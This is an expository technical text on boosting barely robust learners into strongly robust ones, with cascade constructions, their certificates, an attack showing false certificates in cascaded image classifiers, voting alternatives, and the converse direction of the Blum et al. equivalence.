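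The requirements change with β and ε as follows.

| β | Target ε | Rounds | Natural error allowed in each round | Bound on examples drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 6 | 2.5% | 240m |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5% | 1,200m |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 53 | 0.05% | 21,200m |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 300 | 0.05% | 12,000m |

The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the target becomes stricter, but the natural error must fall in proportion to the target. Since m usually grows as the permitted natural error shrinks, a strict target is more demanding than the last column suggests.

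### A second round for the two points

In the earlier example, the inputs are 0 (negative) and 3 (positive), and each can move by up to 1. If the predictor h₁ switches from negative to positive at 0.5, it covers 3 but not 0, so p₁ = 1/2.

In the second round, the algorithm discards every 3 it draws, so it needs about two draws for each example it keeps. The learner receives only zeros, all labelled negative. Suppose it returns the predictor h₂ that labels everything negative. h₂ is stable on any perturbation set and makes no natural error on D_2, so every input is now covered.

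The cascade first applies G₁, which labels inputs below −0.5 negative, labels inputs of 1.5 or more positive, and abstains on the rest. Where G₁ abstains, G₂ labels the input negative. The cascade therefore labels everything below 1.5 negative and everything else positive, which matches the true labelling and has zero robust risk.

The cascade can handle the overlap between the two enlarged sets because it needs h₁ to be stable only over the enlarged set around 3, and h₂ only over the one around 0. The cascade itself is not stable over either enlarged set, since it switches at 1.5, which is within 2 of both points. It converts the learner's stability at distance 2 into stability at distance 1 on a larger share of the inputs.

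The order of the cascade is essential. If G₂ came first, it would output negative everywhere and always misclassify 3. The predictor h₂ has a natural error of 1/2 on D. Its mistake at 3 does not count against it in the proof, because 3 was already covered when the learner trained h₂, and G₁ answers first on all perturbations of 3.

Later rounds supply answers only where earlier classifiers abstain, so they can't correct a natural error when an earlier classifier answers. Suppose h₁ had switched at −1.5 instead of 0.5. It would still cover 3, but it would mislabel 0 as positive. The enlarged set of 0 runs from −2 to 2 and crosses the switch, so 0 would be uncovered, and the second round would again produce an h₂ that labels it correctly. But if an adversary moves 0 to 1, the possible originals run from 0 to 2, h₁ labels all of them positive, and G₁ wrongly answers positive before G₂ is consulted.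 The cascade would be wrong even if nobody moved the 0.

### Making the natural error requirement independent of the target

Corollary 2 uses two layers of boosting to stop the permitted natural error from shrinking with the target.

The first layer uses β-RoBoost to build a cascade that, for any robustly realizable distribution, is robustly correct on at least two thirds of inputs (a robust risk of at most 1/3) with probability at least 2/3. This takes ln(6)/β rounds, or 18 for β = 0.1. The permitted natural error is β/6, and each run of the learner may fail with probability β/(6 ln 6), about 0.9% for the same β.

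A learner that achieves this is strong enough for α-Boost, an older boosting algorithm that trains on successive reweightings of a sample and takes a majority vote. The second layer therefore uses β-RoBoost as its base learner, so each classifier in the vote is a cascade. Blum and colleagues prove that the combination reaches any target ε and δ with the original learner's natural error fixed at β/6. The first layer could use any constant below 1/2 in place of 1/3, so the permitted natural error can be anything below β/4.

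The number of examples is on the order of m₀/(βε) times a squared logarithm, plus log(1/δ)/ε. The term m₀ is essentially the sample size the learner needs for a natural error of β/6, and it does not depend on ε. When ε is small, this total can be much smaller than the bound in Theorem 1. If the learner's sample size grows in inverse proportion to the natural error, which is common when a perfect predictor exists, the bound grows roughly as 1/ε in Corollary 2, compared with roughly 1/ε² in Theorem 1.

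The boosting algorithm requires more training. With the constants in the proof, it needs 1 + 48 ln n rounds of voting on a sample of n examples. For 100,000 examples, that means about 550 cascades of 18 predictors each, or roughly 10,000 runs of the learner, compared with 30 for Theorem 1 at ε = 0.1. The constants are probably loose, but even a tenth as many runs would be impractical for large networks.

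*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* uses the same technique when the learner knows the perturbation set only through an attack routine. The learner runs a resource-intensive algorithm only at a fixed, coarse accuracy and uses boosting to reach the required accuracy, which reduces the number of calls to the attack routine.

Corollary 2 removes ε from the requirement but not β. A learner that is robust on 1% of inputs still needs a natural error of about 0.17%. Blum and colleagues leave open whether this is necessary, and ask whether a learner with a natural error of 1/3 and a small β could be boosted to a robust risk of 1/3.

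### Using unlabelled data

β-RoBoost trains only on unperturbed inputs, so the labels it uses need to be right only there. A predictor that is accurate on unperturbed inputs but robust nowhere could supply them. Theorem 7 builds on this. Blum and colleagues run the learner once on labelled examples to get a predictor ĥ, and then run β-RoBoost on unlabelled inputs to which ĥ assigns the labels. The number of labelled examples is only what the learner needs for one run. The large factor of 4T/ε applies to unlabelled examples, which are often cheap.

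Since ĥ makes some mistakes, the learner must tolerate them. The theorem assumes that if a small share of the training labels is wrong, the new predictor still has a robust region of probability β, and its natural error exceeds the share of wrong labels by at most ε′. With ε′ and the error of ĥ both at most βε/4, the published bound is

Pr[ĥ(x) ≠ c(x)]/β + ε′/β + (1 − β)^T ≤ ε/4 + ε/4 + ε/2 = ε.

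The first term is too small unless the mistakes of ĥ are no more common among the uncovered inputs than among all inputs, and inputs that are hard to cover may well be hard to label. In the worst case, all the mistakes lie among inputs that stay uncovered to the end. Every round then trains on all of them, and each new predictor may add an equal amount of natural error on inputs that it covers. The first term becomes T × Pr[ĥ(x) ≠ c(x)], which is larger by a factor of ln(2/ε), or about 3 for ε = 0.1.

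This is easy to fix by requiring ĥ to be more accurate by that same factor. For β = ε = 0.1, that means an error of about 0.08% instead of 0.25%. The learner must also tolerate a higher share of wrong labels in the late rounds, because the same mistakes make up a larger part of the remaining inputs.

### Using smaller radii in later rounds

Some inputs may be too close to another class for any learner to protect them at the full radius. Blum and colleagues suggest lowering the radius over successive rounds, so that the learner first looks for stability at one radius, then at half that radius on the remaining inputs, then at a quarter, and so on. The cascade then protects different inputs against perturbations of different sizes.

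The paper describes the levels of protection as γ, γ/2, γ/4 and so on, but Lemma 3 gives each input only half the radius at which its predictor is stable. If h₁ is stable within γ of x, then G₁ is guaranteed to answer only for perturbations of x up to γ/2. An input that h₂ covers at radius γ/2 is protected up to γ/4. To protect the first group up to γ, the learner has to start with stability at 2γ.

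The proof still holds with mixed radii. Suppose h₂ is the first predictor to cover x, and an adversary moves x by at most γ/4. G₁ searches within γ/2 of the received input. That ball still contains x, so if G₁ answers, it outputs h₁(x). A wrong answer therefore again requires a natural error.

The radii shrink quickly, though. If each round covers a tenth of the remaining inputs, ten rounds cover 65% of all inputs, but the last ones covered are protected only up to γ/1024, which is negligible. The variant makes sense if smaller radii let the learner cover much more than a tenth in each round, so that two or three rounds are enough.

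## Can the finished cascade be trusted at an individual input?

Theorem 1 limits the share of inputs on which an adversary can fool the cascade, but it does not identify those inputs. If one class makes up a tenth of the data, a cascade with a robust risk of 10% could be vulnerable on every member of that class. Zargarbashi and colleagues similarly warn that their single-run test's guarantee is an average and may not hold for a particular input, class or subpopulation.

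Someone who relies on a cascade's answer for one picture needs a certificate for that picture. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that it is unreliable to reuse the certificate of whichever predictor in the cascade gave the answer. They cite Blum and colleagues' algorithm as an example of the construction they criticise, and they consider cascades unsafe for any task that needs guarantees at individual inputs.

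### A member's certificate does not cover the cascade

Mangal and colleagues treat each member of a cascade as a predictor with a certifier. For each input, a member outputs a label and sometimes a certificate that the label is constant within γ of the input. A certifier is sound if its certificates are always true. The cascade returns the label and certificate of the first member that certifies its label. If none does, it returns the last member's label without a certificate.

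Their Theorem 2.8 shows that the cascade's certificates can be false even when every member's certifier is sound. The counterexample has two members and two inputs, x and x′, at most γ apart. At x, the first member has no certificate and the second has one for the label y, so the cascade outputs y with a certificate. At x′, the first member has a certificate for a different label, y′, so the cascade outputs y′, which makes its certificate at x false. The second member still labels x′ as y, as its own certificate at x guarantees, but the cascade does not use its output at x′.

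This can happen in the example with the inputs 0 (negative) and 3 (positive) and moves of up to 1. Suppose h₁ switches from negative to positive at −0.5 and h₂ labels everything negative. At 0, the range from −1 to 1 includes h₁'s switch at −0.5, so h₁ has no certificate and the cascade outputs "negative", which h₂ certifies. If an adversary moves 0 to 0.6, the range becomes −0.4 to 1.6. h₁ labels all of it positive, so the cascade outputs "positive".

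Here h₁ also mislabels the unperturbed input 0, and every counterexample of this form involves such a mistake. The first member's certificate at x′ covers all points within γ of x′, including x, so that member must label x as y′. The two members therefore give the unperturbed x different labels, and at least one of them is wrong. An early member's natural error can thus make the cascade fail at an input that a later member covers.

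Combining several certificates is safe when they all apply to the same predictor. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to one model and keeps the largest radius any of them proves. This adds little computation because the methods share the same noisy runs of the model. Each radius holds for that model, so the largest does too. In a cascade, the certificates apply to different predictors, and none applies to the cascade itself.

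### False certificates where there is no data

A cascade can have false certificates and still have zero robust risk. In the successful version of the example, h₁ switches at 0.5 and h₂ labels everything negative. h₂ has a certificate at every point because its label never changes, so the cascade has one at every point too. But the cascade's label changes at 1.5, so its certificates are false from 0.5 up to 2.5. The distribution produces only 0 and 3, which lie outside that range, so no allowed move changes the cascade's answer on either.

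Theorem 2.8 rules out using the copied certificate as evidence about a particular input. It does not contradict Theorem 1, because soundness must hold for every possible input, while Theorem 1 concerns only a random input from D.

### The attack on trained cascades

Mangal and colleagues tested cascades from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018), which predates β-RoBoost by four years. Wong and colleagues trained each network to minimise a provable upper bound on its loss under attack. This made the networks robust but also pushed many of their filters to zero, leaving much of their capacity unused. Wong and colleagues therefore trained further networks only on the examples that earlier networks could not certify.

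This resembles β-RoBoost, but Wong and colleagues discarded examples certified at radius γ, whereas β-RoBoost requires a certificate at 2γ, and they set no limit on natural error. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel changing by at most 2/255, a cascade of residual networks (deep networks with shortcut connections) lowered the reported robust error from 46.11% to 36.41% but raised natural error from 31.72% to 35.93%. They expected this increase because cascading tends to bring the two errors closer together.

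Mangal and colleagues downloaded the trained networks and attacked 15 cascades of two to seven members. They left out the residual cascades for pixelwise changes, including the one with 36.41% error, because the public files contained only one network for each.

For each picture x, the attack targets the last member and every other member whose label at x differs from the cascade's. It skips the rest because a member that agrees with the cascade at x cannot have a certificate for a different label within γ of x. The attack then searches for a perturbation at which a targeted member has a certificate and all earlier members lack one. The last member needs only a wrong label, not a certificate, because the cascade uses its label by default.

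Computing certificates at each of the search's 100 steps would take a lot of computation, so the attack uses the networks' scores instead. It raises the targeted member's score for its own label and pushes the earlier members towards equal scores for all classes, which usually brings the picture closer to their decision boundaries.

The table gives the results as percentages of the test set. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The first nine rows limit the change to each pixel, and the last six limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. "Exact" means that training used the exact bound instead of a faster estimate.

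| Images and network | Radius | Best single member, certified and correct | Cascade, claimed certified and correct | Cascade, correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, small, exact | 0.1 | 95.54 | 96.33 | 11.17 |
| MNIST, small | 0.1 | 94.94 | 96.07 | 17.51 |
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 95.55 | 96.27 | 13.27 |
| MNIST, small | 0.3 | 56.21 | 65.41 | 7.67 |
| MNIST, large | 0.3 | 58.02 | 65.50 | 9.65 |
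| CIFAR-10, small | 2/255 | 46.43 | 56.65 | 50.13 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 2/255 | 52.65 | 64.87 | 58.15 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 8/255 | 20.58 | 28.32 | 23.79 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 8/255 | 16.04 | 20.83 | 17.15 |
| MNIST, small, exact | 1.58 | 43.52 | 75.58 | 43.46 |
| MNIST, small | 1.58 | 43.34 | 74.66 | 45.73 |
| MNIST, large | 1.58 | 43.96 | 74.50 | 35.81 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 36/255 | 46.05 | 49.89 | 49.27 |
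| CIFAR-10, large | 36/255 | 50.26 | 58.72 | 57.17 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 36/255 | 51.65 | 58.65 | 56.68 |

The attack found false certificates in every cascade. In the first row, it reduced accuracy from the claimed 96.33% (97% in the paper's abstract) to 11.17%.

Mangal and colleagues also write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the certified accuracy of its best member. In their table, it is lower in only seven of the 15 rows, all on MNIST, and in one of those the difference is 0.06 percentage points. It is higher in the other MNIST row and all seven CIFAR-10 rows. For the large CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, the cascade's accuracy under attack is 58.15%, and its best member's certified accuracy is 52.65%.

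The CIFAR-10 rows do not show whether the cascades are more robust than their best members, either. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on a cascade's true robust accuracy, because a better attack could succeed on more pictures. The best member's certified accuracy is a lower bound on that member's true robust accuracy, because a network can be robust where the certifier fails. Using real certificates in the search made the attack somewhat stronger on one MNIST cascade, lowering accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%. On a small CIFAR-10 cascade, the difference was less than one percentage point.

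### Why the MNIST cascades failed so badly

In the first row of the table, the best member is also the first network in the cascade. It is correct and certified at radius 0.1 on 95.54% of the digits, but the cascade is correct under attack on only 11.17%. So on at least 84% of the digits, the attack succeeded even though the first network was correct and certified.

The first network cannot have given the wrong answers on these digits, because its label is constant within 0.1 of each of them. It must have failed to certify the perturbed digit x′, which can happen because a certificate at x′ has to cover points up to 0.2 from the original x, while the certificate at x covers only points within 0.1. The cascade then passed x′ to later networks, which had trained only on the few digits that earlier networks could not certify. These later networks do poorly on ordinary digits. An equal vote among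 all six networks is right on 61.68% of the unperturbed test set, compared with 98.96% for the first network alone.

The enlarged perturbation set prevents this kind of failure. By Lemma 3, if the first network's label were constant within 0.2 of x, the first abstaining classifier would always answer. A cascade that filters examples at radius 0.1, as these do, should therefore use certificates at radius 0.05 to decide when to answer, and aim to withstand changes of up to 0.05.

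The CIFAR-10 networks also violate the condition on natural error. The best of the large networks at 2/255 misclassifies 32.3% of unperturbed images. For a target robust risk of 10%, Theorem 1 allows a natural error of at most 5%, even if the network is robust on every input. The attack exposes a flaw in how Wong and colleagues certified their cascades, but it does not test a cascade that meets the conditions of Theorem 1.

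### A sound certificate

Lemma 3 gives a sound certificate for a cascade, although neither paper states it. Suppose that

- the label of h_t is constant over the enlarged perturbation set of x (for balls, within 2γ of x), and
- h₁, …, h_t all give the unperturbed x the same label y.

Then the cascade outputs y on every z in U(x).

To see why, take any z in U(x). G_t answers at z by the first half of Lemma 3, so the cascade's answer comes from G_t or some earlier G_s. Whenever G_s answers at z, its answer is h_s(x) by the second half of the lemma, and h_s(x) equals y for every s up to t.

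The certificate needs one check at radius 2γ and t ordinary predictions. It handles the earlier examples correctly. When h₁ switches at −0.5, it labels 0 positive and h₂ labels 0 negative, so 0 gets no certificate. When h₁ switches at 0.5, both members label 0 negative, and 0 gets a certificate. The point 1.4, where the copied certificate was false, gets no certificate because the two members disagree there.

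Under the conditions of Theorem 1, nearly all inputs get this certificate, provided that the defender can check the enlarged set. Let t be the first round whose predictor covers x. If h₁, …, h_t all label x correctly, they agree, and x gets a certificate for the correct label. Otherwise, either no round covers x or some h_s made a natural error at x while x was still uncovered. The proof of Theorem 1 bounds the probability that either happens by ε. So at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs get a certificate for the correct label, or at least 90% in the running example, where β = ε = 0.1.

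With an incomplete certifier, which may miss some robust inputs, the argument needs the same extra assumption as the proof of Theorem 1. If certification succeeds at radius 2γ around x, it must also succeed at radius γ around every z within γ of x. Certifiers based on a Lipschitz bound, which limits the change in the gap between the top scores to at most L per unit of distance, have this property. If the gap exceeds 2γL at x, it exceeds γL at every such z, which is enough for a certificate there. Randomized smoothing also has the property if the exact vote shares are known, but in practice they are estimated from samples, and the estimate at some z may be too low for a certificate.

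This also assumes that the members' certificates are true. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier with a machine-checked proof of soundness. While building it, the developers found soundness errors in the design and code of earlier certifiers. Such an error in an early member could make the cascade return wrong answers on inputs that later members handle correctly.

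### What the defender knows about a received input

The certificate above applies at the unperturbed input x, so it suits evaluation on a test set. A deployed cascade receives an input z, which may be perturbed, and has no access to x. If G_s answers at z, Lemma 3 guarantees only that the answer is the label h_s gives to x, and that label may be wrong.

For balls, the defender can also apply the certificate at z. If some h_t has a certificate at radius 2γ around z and h₁, …, h_t agree at z, the cascade's label is constant within γ of z. The original input x is within γ of z, so the cascade would have given it the same label. But an adversary may be able to choose a z where this check fails, even if x has a certificate.

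### Certificates for a weighted vote

Mangal and colleagues propose a weighted vote as a sound alternative to cascades. Each member has a fixed weight, the weights add up to 1, and the label with the most weight wins. The vote is certified at x if the certified weight for the winning label exceeds the total uncertified weight plus the certified weight for any single rival label.

This rule assumes the worst case, in which every member without a certificate switches to the same rival. Members with certificates cannot change their labels within γ of x, so if the winner would still be ahead after that switch, no allowed perturbation can change the result.

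Mangal and colleagues give an example with 100 inputs and three members of equal weight, each correct and certified on 50. Exactly two members are correct and certified on each of the first 75 inputs, so the vote is correct and certified on all 75.

A vote cannot turn robustness on a small fraction of inputs into robustness on nearly all of them. For the vote to have a certificate at x, members with more than half the total weight must have certificates there. If each member has certificates on at most 10% of inputs, the members certified at an input hold at most 10% of the weight on average, so they hold more than half of it on fewer than 20% of inputs. This is true for any choice of weights and any number of members. A vote that is certified on 90% of inputs needs members that are certified on more than 45% of inputs on average.

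Voting also did poorly in experiments. An equal vote among the networks of Wong and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 0.01% for the exact MNIST cascade at radius 0.1, and 18.07% for the large CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. These networks had trained on different leftover inputs and were rarely robust on the same images. When Mangal and colleagues learned the weights from data, one network usually received nearly all the weight, and the vote matched the best single network in 14 of 15 cases and did worse in the other.

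Mangal and colleagues then trained three networks on the full data for each of eight settings, varying only the randomness in training. These networks were too similar for the vote to help. Across all 23 comparisons, neither kind of vote had higher certified accuracy than the best single network. They suggest training members for a better balance of overlap and difference, but leave this to future work.

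### Certifying the whole ensemble

More recently, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, certified the combined classifier directly instead of combining its members' certificates, which avoids the mistake in the cascades. They trained several networks with different amounts of random noise and applied randomized smoothing to their weighted vote. They certify a radius if, with high confidence, the leading class wins on more than half of the noisy copies of the input, and otherwise abstain. They report higher certified accuracy on average at larger radii than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, but each noisy copy has to pass through every network.

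*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) also certifies a smoothed vote as a whole. If the two leading classes have probabilities p_A and p_B under noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is

R = √(−2σ² ln(1 − (√p_A − √p_B)²)).

With probabilities of 90% and 10%, this is about 1.01σ. In practice, the calculation uses a lower estimate of p_A and an upper estimate of p_B.

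The same approach could certify a smoothed cascade, but it would take an enormous amount of computation. If smoothing needs 2,000 noisy copies of an input, and checking whether a member answers on each copy takes 2,000 runs, a single member requires four million runs per input. The smoothed cascade would also be a different classifier, to which Theorem 1 does not apply.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) combines members' own certificates, but against an adversary who changes labels in the training data. Each member trains on a separate part of the data, so each changed label affects only one member. The method calculates how many changes it takes to switch each member's vote, then finds the fewest changes that would flip the majority. On CIFAR-10, ten members analysed with this method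 withstood up to 26.5% more label changes in the median than 1,000 members analysed under the older assumption that a single change can switch any vote. This gain depends on the adversary having to divide a limited number of changes among the members. An adversary who perturbs an input doesn't have to divide anything, because the same perturbation reaches every member.

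## Does strong robustness in turn require partial robustness to the larger set?

Theorem 1 shows that partial robustness to the enlarged perturbation set is enough to build a strongly robust learner. Theorem 4 of Blum and colleagues shows the converse, that any task allowing strong robustness also allows an accurate predictor with partial robustness to the enlarged set. For any perturbation set and any ε below 1/4, they convert a learner with robust risk at most ε into one whose predictors have natural error at most 2ε and a robust region of probability at least (1 − ε)/2 for the enlarged set. The permitted failure probability doubles from δ to 2δ. For example, a learner with a robust risk of 10% can be converted into one whose predictors are robust to the enlarged set on at least 45% of inputs.

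The conversion has to change the predictor, because a strongly robust predictor may not be robust to the enlarged set on any input. The earlier example had the inputs 0 (negative) and 3 (positive) and allowed moves of up to 1. The predictor that switches at 1.5 has zero robust risk there, but its label changes within distance 2 of each input.

### Extending one label

The new learner works as follows when there are two labels.

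1. Run the strongly robust learner to get a predictor ĥ.
2. For each label y, find every input to which ĥ robustly gives that label, meaning that ĥ outputs y on the input and on all its allowed perturbations. This includes inputs that the distribution never produces.
3. Build a predictor g_y that outputs y on all those inputs and on everything that shares a perturbation with one of them. Everywhere else, g_y outputs the other label.
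4. Draw fresh examples, keep those in the robust region of ĥ, and count the labels that ĥ gives them. Return g_y for the more common label y.

In symbols, g_y(x) = y exactly when x is in U⁻¹(U)(x̃) for some x̃ in Rob_U(ĥ) with ĥ(x̃) = y. When each U(x) is a ball of radius γ around x, step 3 extends the label y to every point within 2γ of such an x̃.

In the two-point example, let ĥ be the predictor that switches at 1.5. It robustly labels every number below 0.5 negative and every number 2.5 or above positive. Extending the negative label by 2 gives a predictor g₋ that switches at 2.5, and extending the positive label by 2 gives a predictor g₊ that switches at 0.5.

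| Predictor | Switches at | Constant within 1 of 0? | Constant within 1 of 3? | Constant within 2 of 0? | Constant within 2 of 3? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ĥ | 1.5 | yes | yes | no | no |
| g₋ | 2.5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| g₊ | 0.5 | no | yes | no | yes |

All three predictors classify the unperturbed inputs correctly. Each extension gains robustness within 2 of one input and loses robustness within 1 of the other, so its robust risk rises from 0 to 1/2. The extensions are used to prove that a barely robust learner exists, and they would be poor choices for a deployed classifier.

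### The proof of Lemma 5

Lemma 5 bounds the natural error and the robust region of g_y. The main step is to show that g_y agrees with ĥ on the whole robust region of ĥ. We take the positive label as an example.

If ĥ robustly labels x positive, then g₊ does too, because x shares a perturbation with itself. Suppose instead that ĥ robustly labels x negative. Then g₊ could label x positive only if x shared some perturbation z with an input x̃ that ĥ robustly labels positive. But ĥ(z) would have to be positive, because z is a perturbation of x̃, and negative, because z is a perturbation of x. No such z exists, so g₊ labels x negative. So g₊ extends the positive label only to inputs where ĥ is not robust. In the example, the positive label extends down to 0.5, where the robust negative inputs end.

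It follows that g₊ can mislabel an unperturbed input x only if ĥ is not robust at x, or if ĥ is robust at x but wrong. Each case has probability at most ε, which gives the published bound of 2ε. The bound can be improved to ε. The two cases exclude each other, and in both of them an adversary can get a wrong answer from ĥ, so their combined probability is at most the robust risk of ĥ. (This assumes that the adversary may leave an input alone, which the published proof also needs.)

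If ĥ robustly labels x positive, the extension includes the entire enlarged set of x, so g₊ is constant there. The robust region of ĥ has probability at least 1 − ε, and one of the two labels covers at least half of it. Extending that label gives a classifier that is constant on the enlarged set for at least a (1 − ε)/2 fraction of inputs.

Requiring ε < 1/4 keeps the bound of 2ε below 1/2. A guarantee of natural error 1/2 would be worthless, since a predictor that always outputs the more common label achieves it and is robust everywhere.

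Step 4 has a small gap. Blum and colleagues use (64/9) ln(1/δ) examples, or 22 for δ = 5%, to find the more common label. If ĥ labels 51% of its robust region positive, most of the 22 examples will be labeled negative about 38% of the time. The error comes from a term in their probability bound that is printed as (1/2 − 1/p)² but should be (2 − 1/p)², where p is the share of the more common label.

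The mistake does little harm because a label that falls just short of a majority still covers almost half of the robust region. With 600 examples, the chosen label covers at least 45% of it with probability 95%. If the original learner can reach any robust risk, the new one can also achieve a fraction of exactly (1 − ε)/2. To do so, it aims for a robust risk of ε/2 and uses 8 ln(1/δ)/ε² examples to choose the label, or about 2,400 for ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%.

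### Why half is the most one can expect

The points 0 and 3 also show that no other conversion could guarantee more than half. If each point has probability 1/2, a natural error below 1/2 means the predictor labels both correctly. Their enlarged sets overlap, so a predictor robust to radius 2 at both points would have to assign conflicting labels in the overlap. The robust region therefore has probability at most 1/2.

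A fraction of (1 − ε)/2 is always achievable. Such conflicts arise only between inputs with different labels, so requiring robustness only on inputs with one of the two labels removes them all. If one label accounts for 90% of the robust region of ĥ, the same construction gives a fraction of 0.9(1 − ε).

With more than two labels, the guaranteed fraction is (1 − ε)/|Y|, where ε is the robust risk and |Y| is the number of labels. If the robust risk is 10%, the fraction is 9% with ten labels and 0.09% with a thousand. The construction extends the most common label and can keep the labels of ĥ everywhere else.

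This can't be improved in general either. Suppose three inputs with three different labels are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 3. Discs of radius 1 around the corners are disjoint, but any two discs of radius 2 overlap, so a predictor that is right on all three corners can be robust to radius 2 on at most one. The same argument works for any number of inputs in a space with enough dimensions, because they can all be equally far apart.

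These limits come from distributions whose classes are far enough apart for the ordinary perturbation set but not for the enlarged one. If the two inputs were 0 and 5, a predictor that switched at 2.5 would be robust to radius 2 at both. For images at the usual radius of 0.031, the enlarged balls overlap only if two images are within 0.124 of each other. By the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are that close, but at least one such pair in SVHN is. But a barely robust learner must handle every robustly realizable distribution, so its guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

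### What is equivalent and what is not

Corollary I combines the two directions. For any perturbation set U, a class of labellings is strongly robustly learnable with respect to U if and only if it is barely robustly learnable with respect to U⁻¹(U). Here, a class is learnable if a single learner works for every labelling in it. The learner may return predictors outside the class, as cascades and extended predictors often are. The definition of "barely robustly learnable" must require the natural error to be small compared with β, because otherwise a constant predictor would qualify.

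The equivalence concerns which classes are learnable, so a strongly robust learner need not itself be barely robust. In the two-point task, for example, a learner that always returned the predictor switching at 1.5 would be perfect for moves of up to 1, but that predictor would not be robust to moves of 2.

The error rates and sample sizes don't match exactly, either. Suppose a strongly robust learner is converted into a barely robust one, and β-RoBoost is then applied to reach a robust risk of 10%. With β just below one half, Theorem 1 permits a natural error of about 2.5%. Under the published bound of 2ε, the original learner would need a robust risk of about 1.2%, far below the final 10%. β-RoBoost also multiplies the number of examples by up to 4T/ε, whereas the conversion in Theorem 4 only adds the examples needed to choose a label.

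The gap in computing time is larger. Evaluating g_y at x requires searching the enlarged set of x for an input to which ĥ robustly gives the label y. For a neural network, this means searching a ball of radius 2γ for the centre of a ball of radius γ on which the label is constant. β-RoBoost also has a hard step, since it must check whether earlier predictors cover an example. Blum and colleagues leave open whether the two kinds of learning are computationally equivalent.

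### Classes for which both sides hold anyway

Other results already show that strong robustness is possible for many classes. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs to which its members can assign every combination of labels. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that every class of finite VC dimension d is strongly robustly learnable for every perturbation set, but their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with d. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, reduced the bound to the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which matches ordinary learning up to a constant factor. Montasser independently obtained the same bound. By Theorem 4, these classes are also barely robustly learnable for the enlarged set, with β close to one half.

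Both 2026 methods train many predictors, each to make as few robust errors as possible on a random part of the data, and take a majority vote. A single such predictor can have a high robust risk however much data it gets, but on most inputs, no single perturbation causes errors in more than a small share of the predictors. Neither method uses the enlarged set, but both need a routine that minimises robust errors on training data, and adversarial training is only a heuristic for this. β-RoBoost can instead use any learner that meets its condition.

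A learner that needs few examples may still need a lot of computation. Montasser also proved that, for some families of classes with VC dimension d, a learner that relies on this routine must call it at least 2^(d+1) − 1 times, no matter how many examples it has. For d = 10, that is 2,047 calls.

Corollary I also covers classes of infinite VC dimension, some of which are robustly learnable. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) notes that finite VC dimension is sufficient but not necessary for robust learnability. A trivial example uses the adversary who can replace any picture with a blank. The class of all labellings of pictures has infinite VC dimension, but a robustly realizable distribution can contain only one label, so a learner can learn that label from one example and always output it.

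### Raising robustness to the enlarged set

Corollary II combines the two directions to show that robustness to the enlarged set can itself be boosted. Suppose a learner is robust to the enlarged set on 1% of inputs and has a small enough natural error for Corollary 2. The two layers of boosting turn it into a learner with any target robust risk for the ordinary perturbation set, such as 2%. The extension in Theorem 4 then produces a learner that is robust to the enlarged set on 49% of inputs, with a natural error of at most 4%.

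(The corollary is printed with the condition δ > δ₀ for the target failure probability, which should evidently be δ < δ₀.)

More rounds cannot raise the guarantee above one half, because the distribution on the points 0 and 3 is still robustly realizable. A higher guarantee requires stronger assumptions. One can apply Theorem 1 with the enlarged set as the perturbation set. For balls, the learner then needs stability within 4γ on a fraction of inputs, and the distribution must be robustly realizable for changes of up to 2γ. The second requirement excludes the distribution on 0 and 3, since changes of up to 2 can move both points to 1.5.

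### Two senses of "necessary"

Blum and colleagues call barely robust learning "necessary" for strongly robust learning, but they use the word for two different claims. Theorem 4 shows that a barely robust learner exists wherever a strongly robust one does, so any other condition sufficient for strong robustness also implies barely robust learnability. But training a strongly robust predictor does not require training a barely robust one first, and the majority votes of 2026 are built without that step.

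The other claim is that the definition of a barely robust learner must require robustness to the enlarged set, not just to U. Theorem 4 does not establish this. A strongly robust learner is already robust to U on a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, so partial robustness to U is also necessary in the first sense. It cannot replace partial robustness to the enlarged set because it is not sufficient when β is at most one half, which Blum and colleagues prove separately in Theorem 6 with a specially constructed class.

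## When does weaker robustness fail to amplify?

A learner can violate the conditions of Theorem 1 in two ways. If its predictors are stable only over the intended set U, boosting still works when they are correct and stable on more than half the inputs, but it can fail completely just below one half. If they are stable over the enlarged set but make more natural errors than the theorem allows, boosting still works when the natural error is below β/2, but it can fail completely above that.

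### Boosting by majority vote

A predictor is robustly right on x if it gives the correct label to x and to every allowed perturbation of x. Its robust risk is the probability that it is not robustly right. If a learner has robust risk below one half on every robustly realizable distribution, ordinary boosting applies, with "robustly right" in place of "right". Blum and colleagues use α-Boost, an algorithm from Schapire and Freund's 2012 textbook on boosting. Their version starts from a learner with robust risk of at most 1/3.

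1. Give n labelled examples equal weight.
2. Draw a fixed number of examples according to the weights, run the learner on them, and check that the predictor is robustly right on at least two thirds of the weight. If it isn't, repeat this step.
3. Wherever the predictor is robustly right, multiply the example's weight by e^(−1/4), or about 0.78. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1 + 48 ln n rounds, and output the majority vote of all the predictors.

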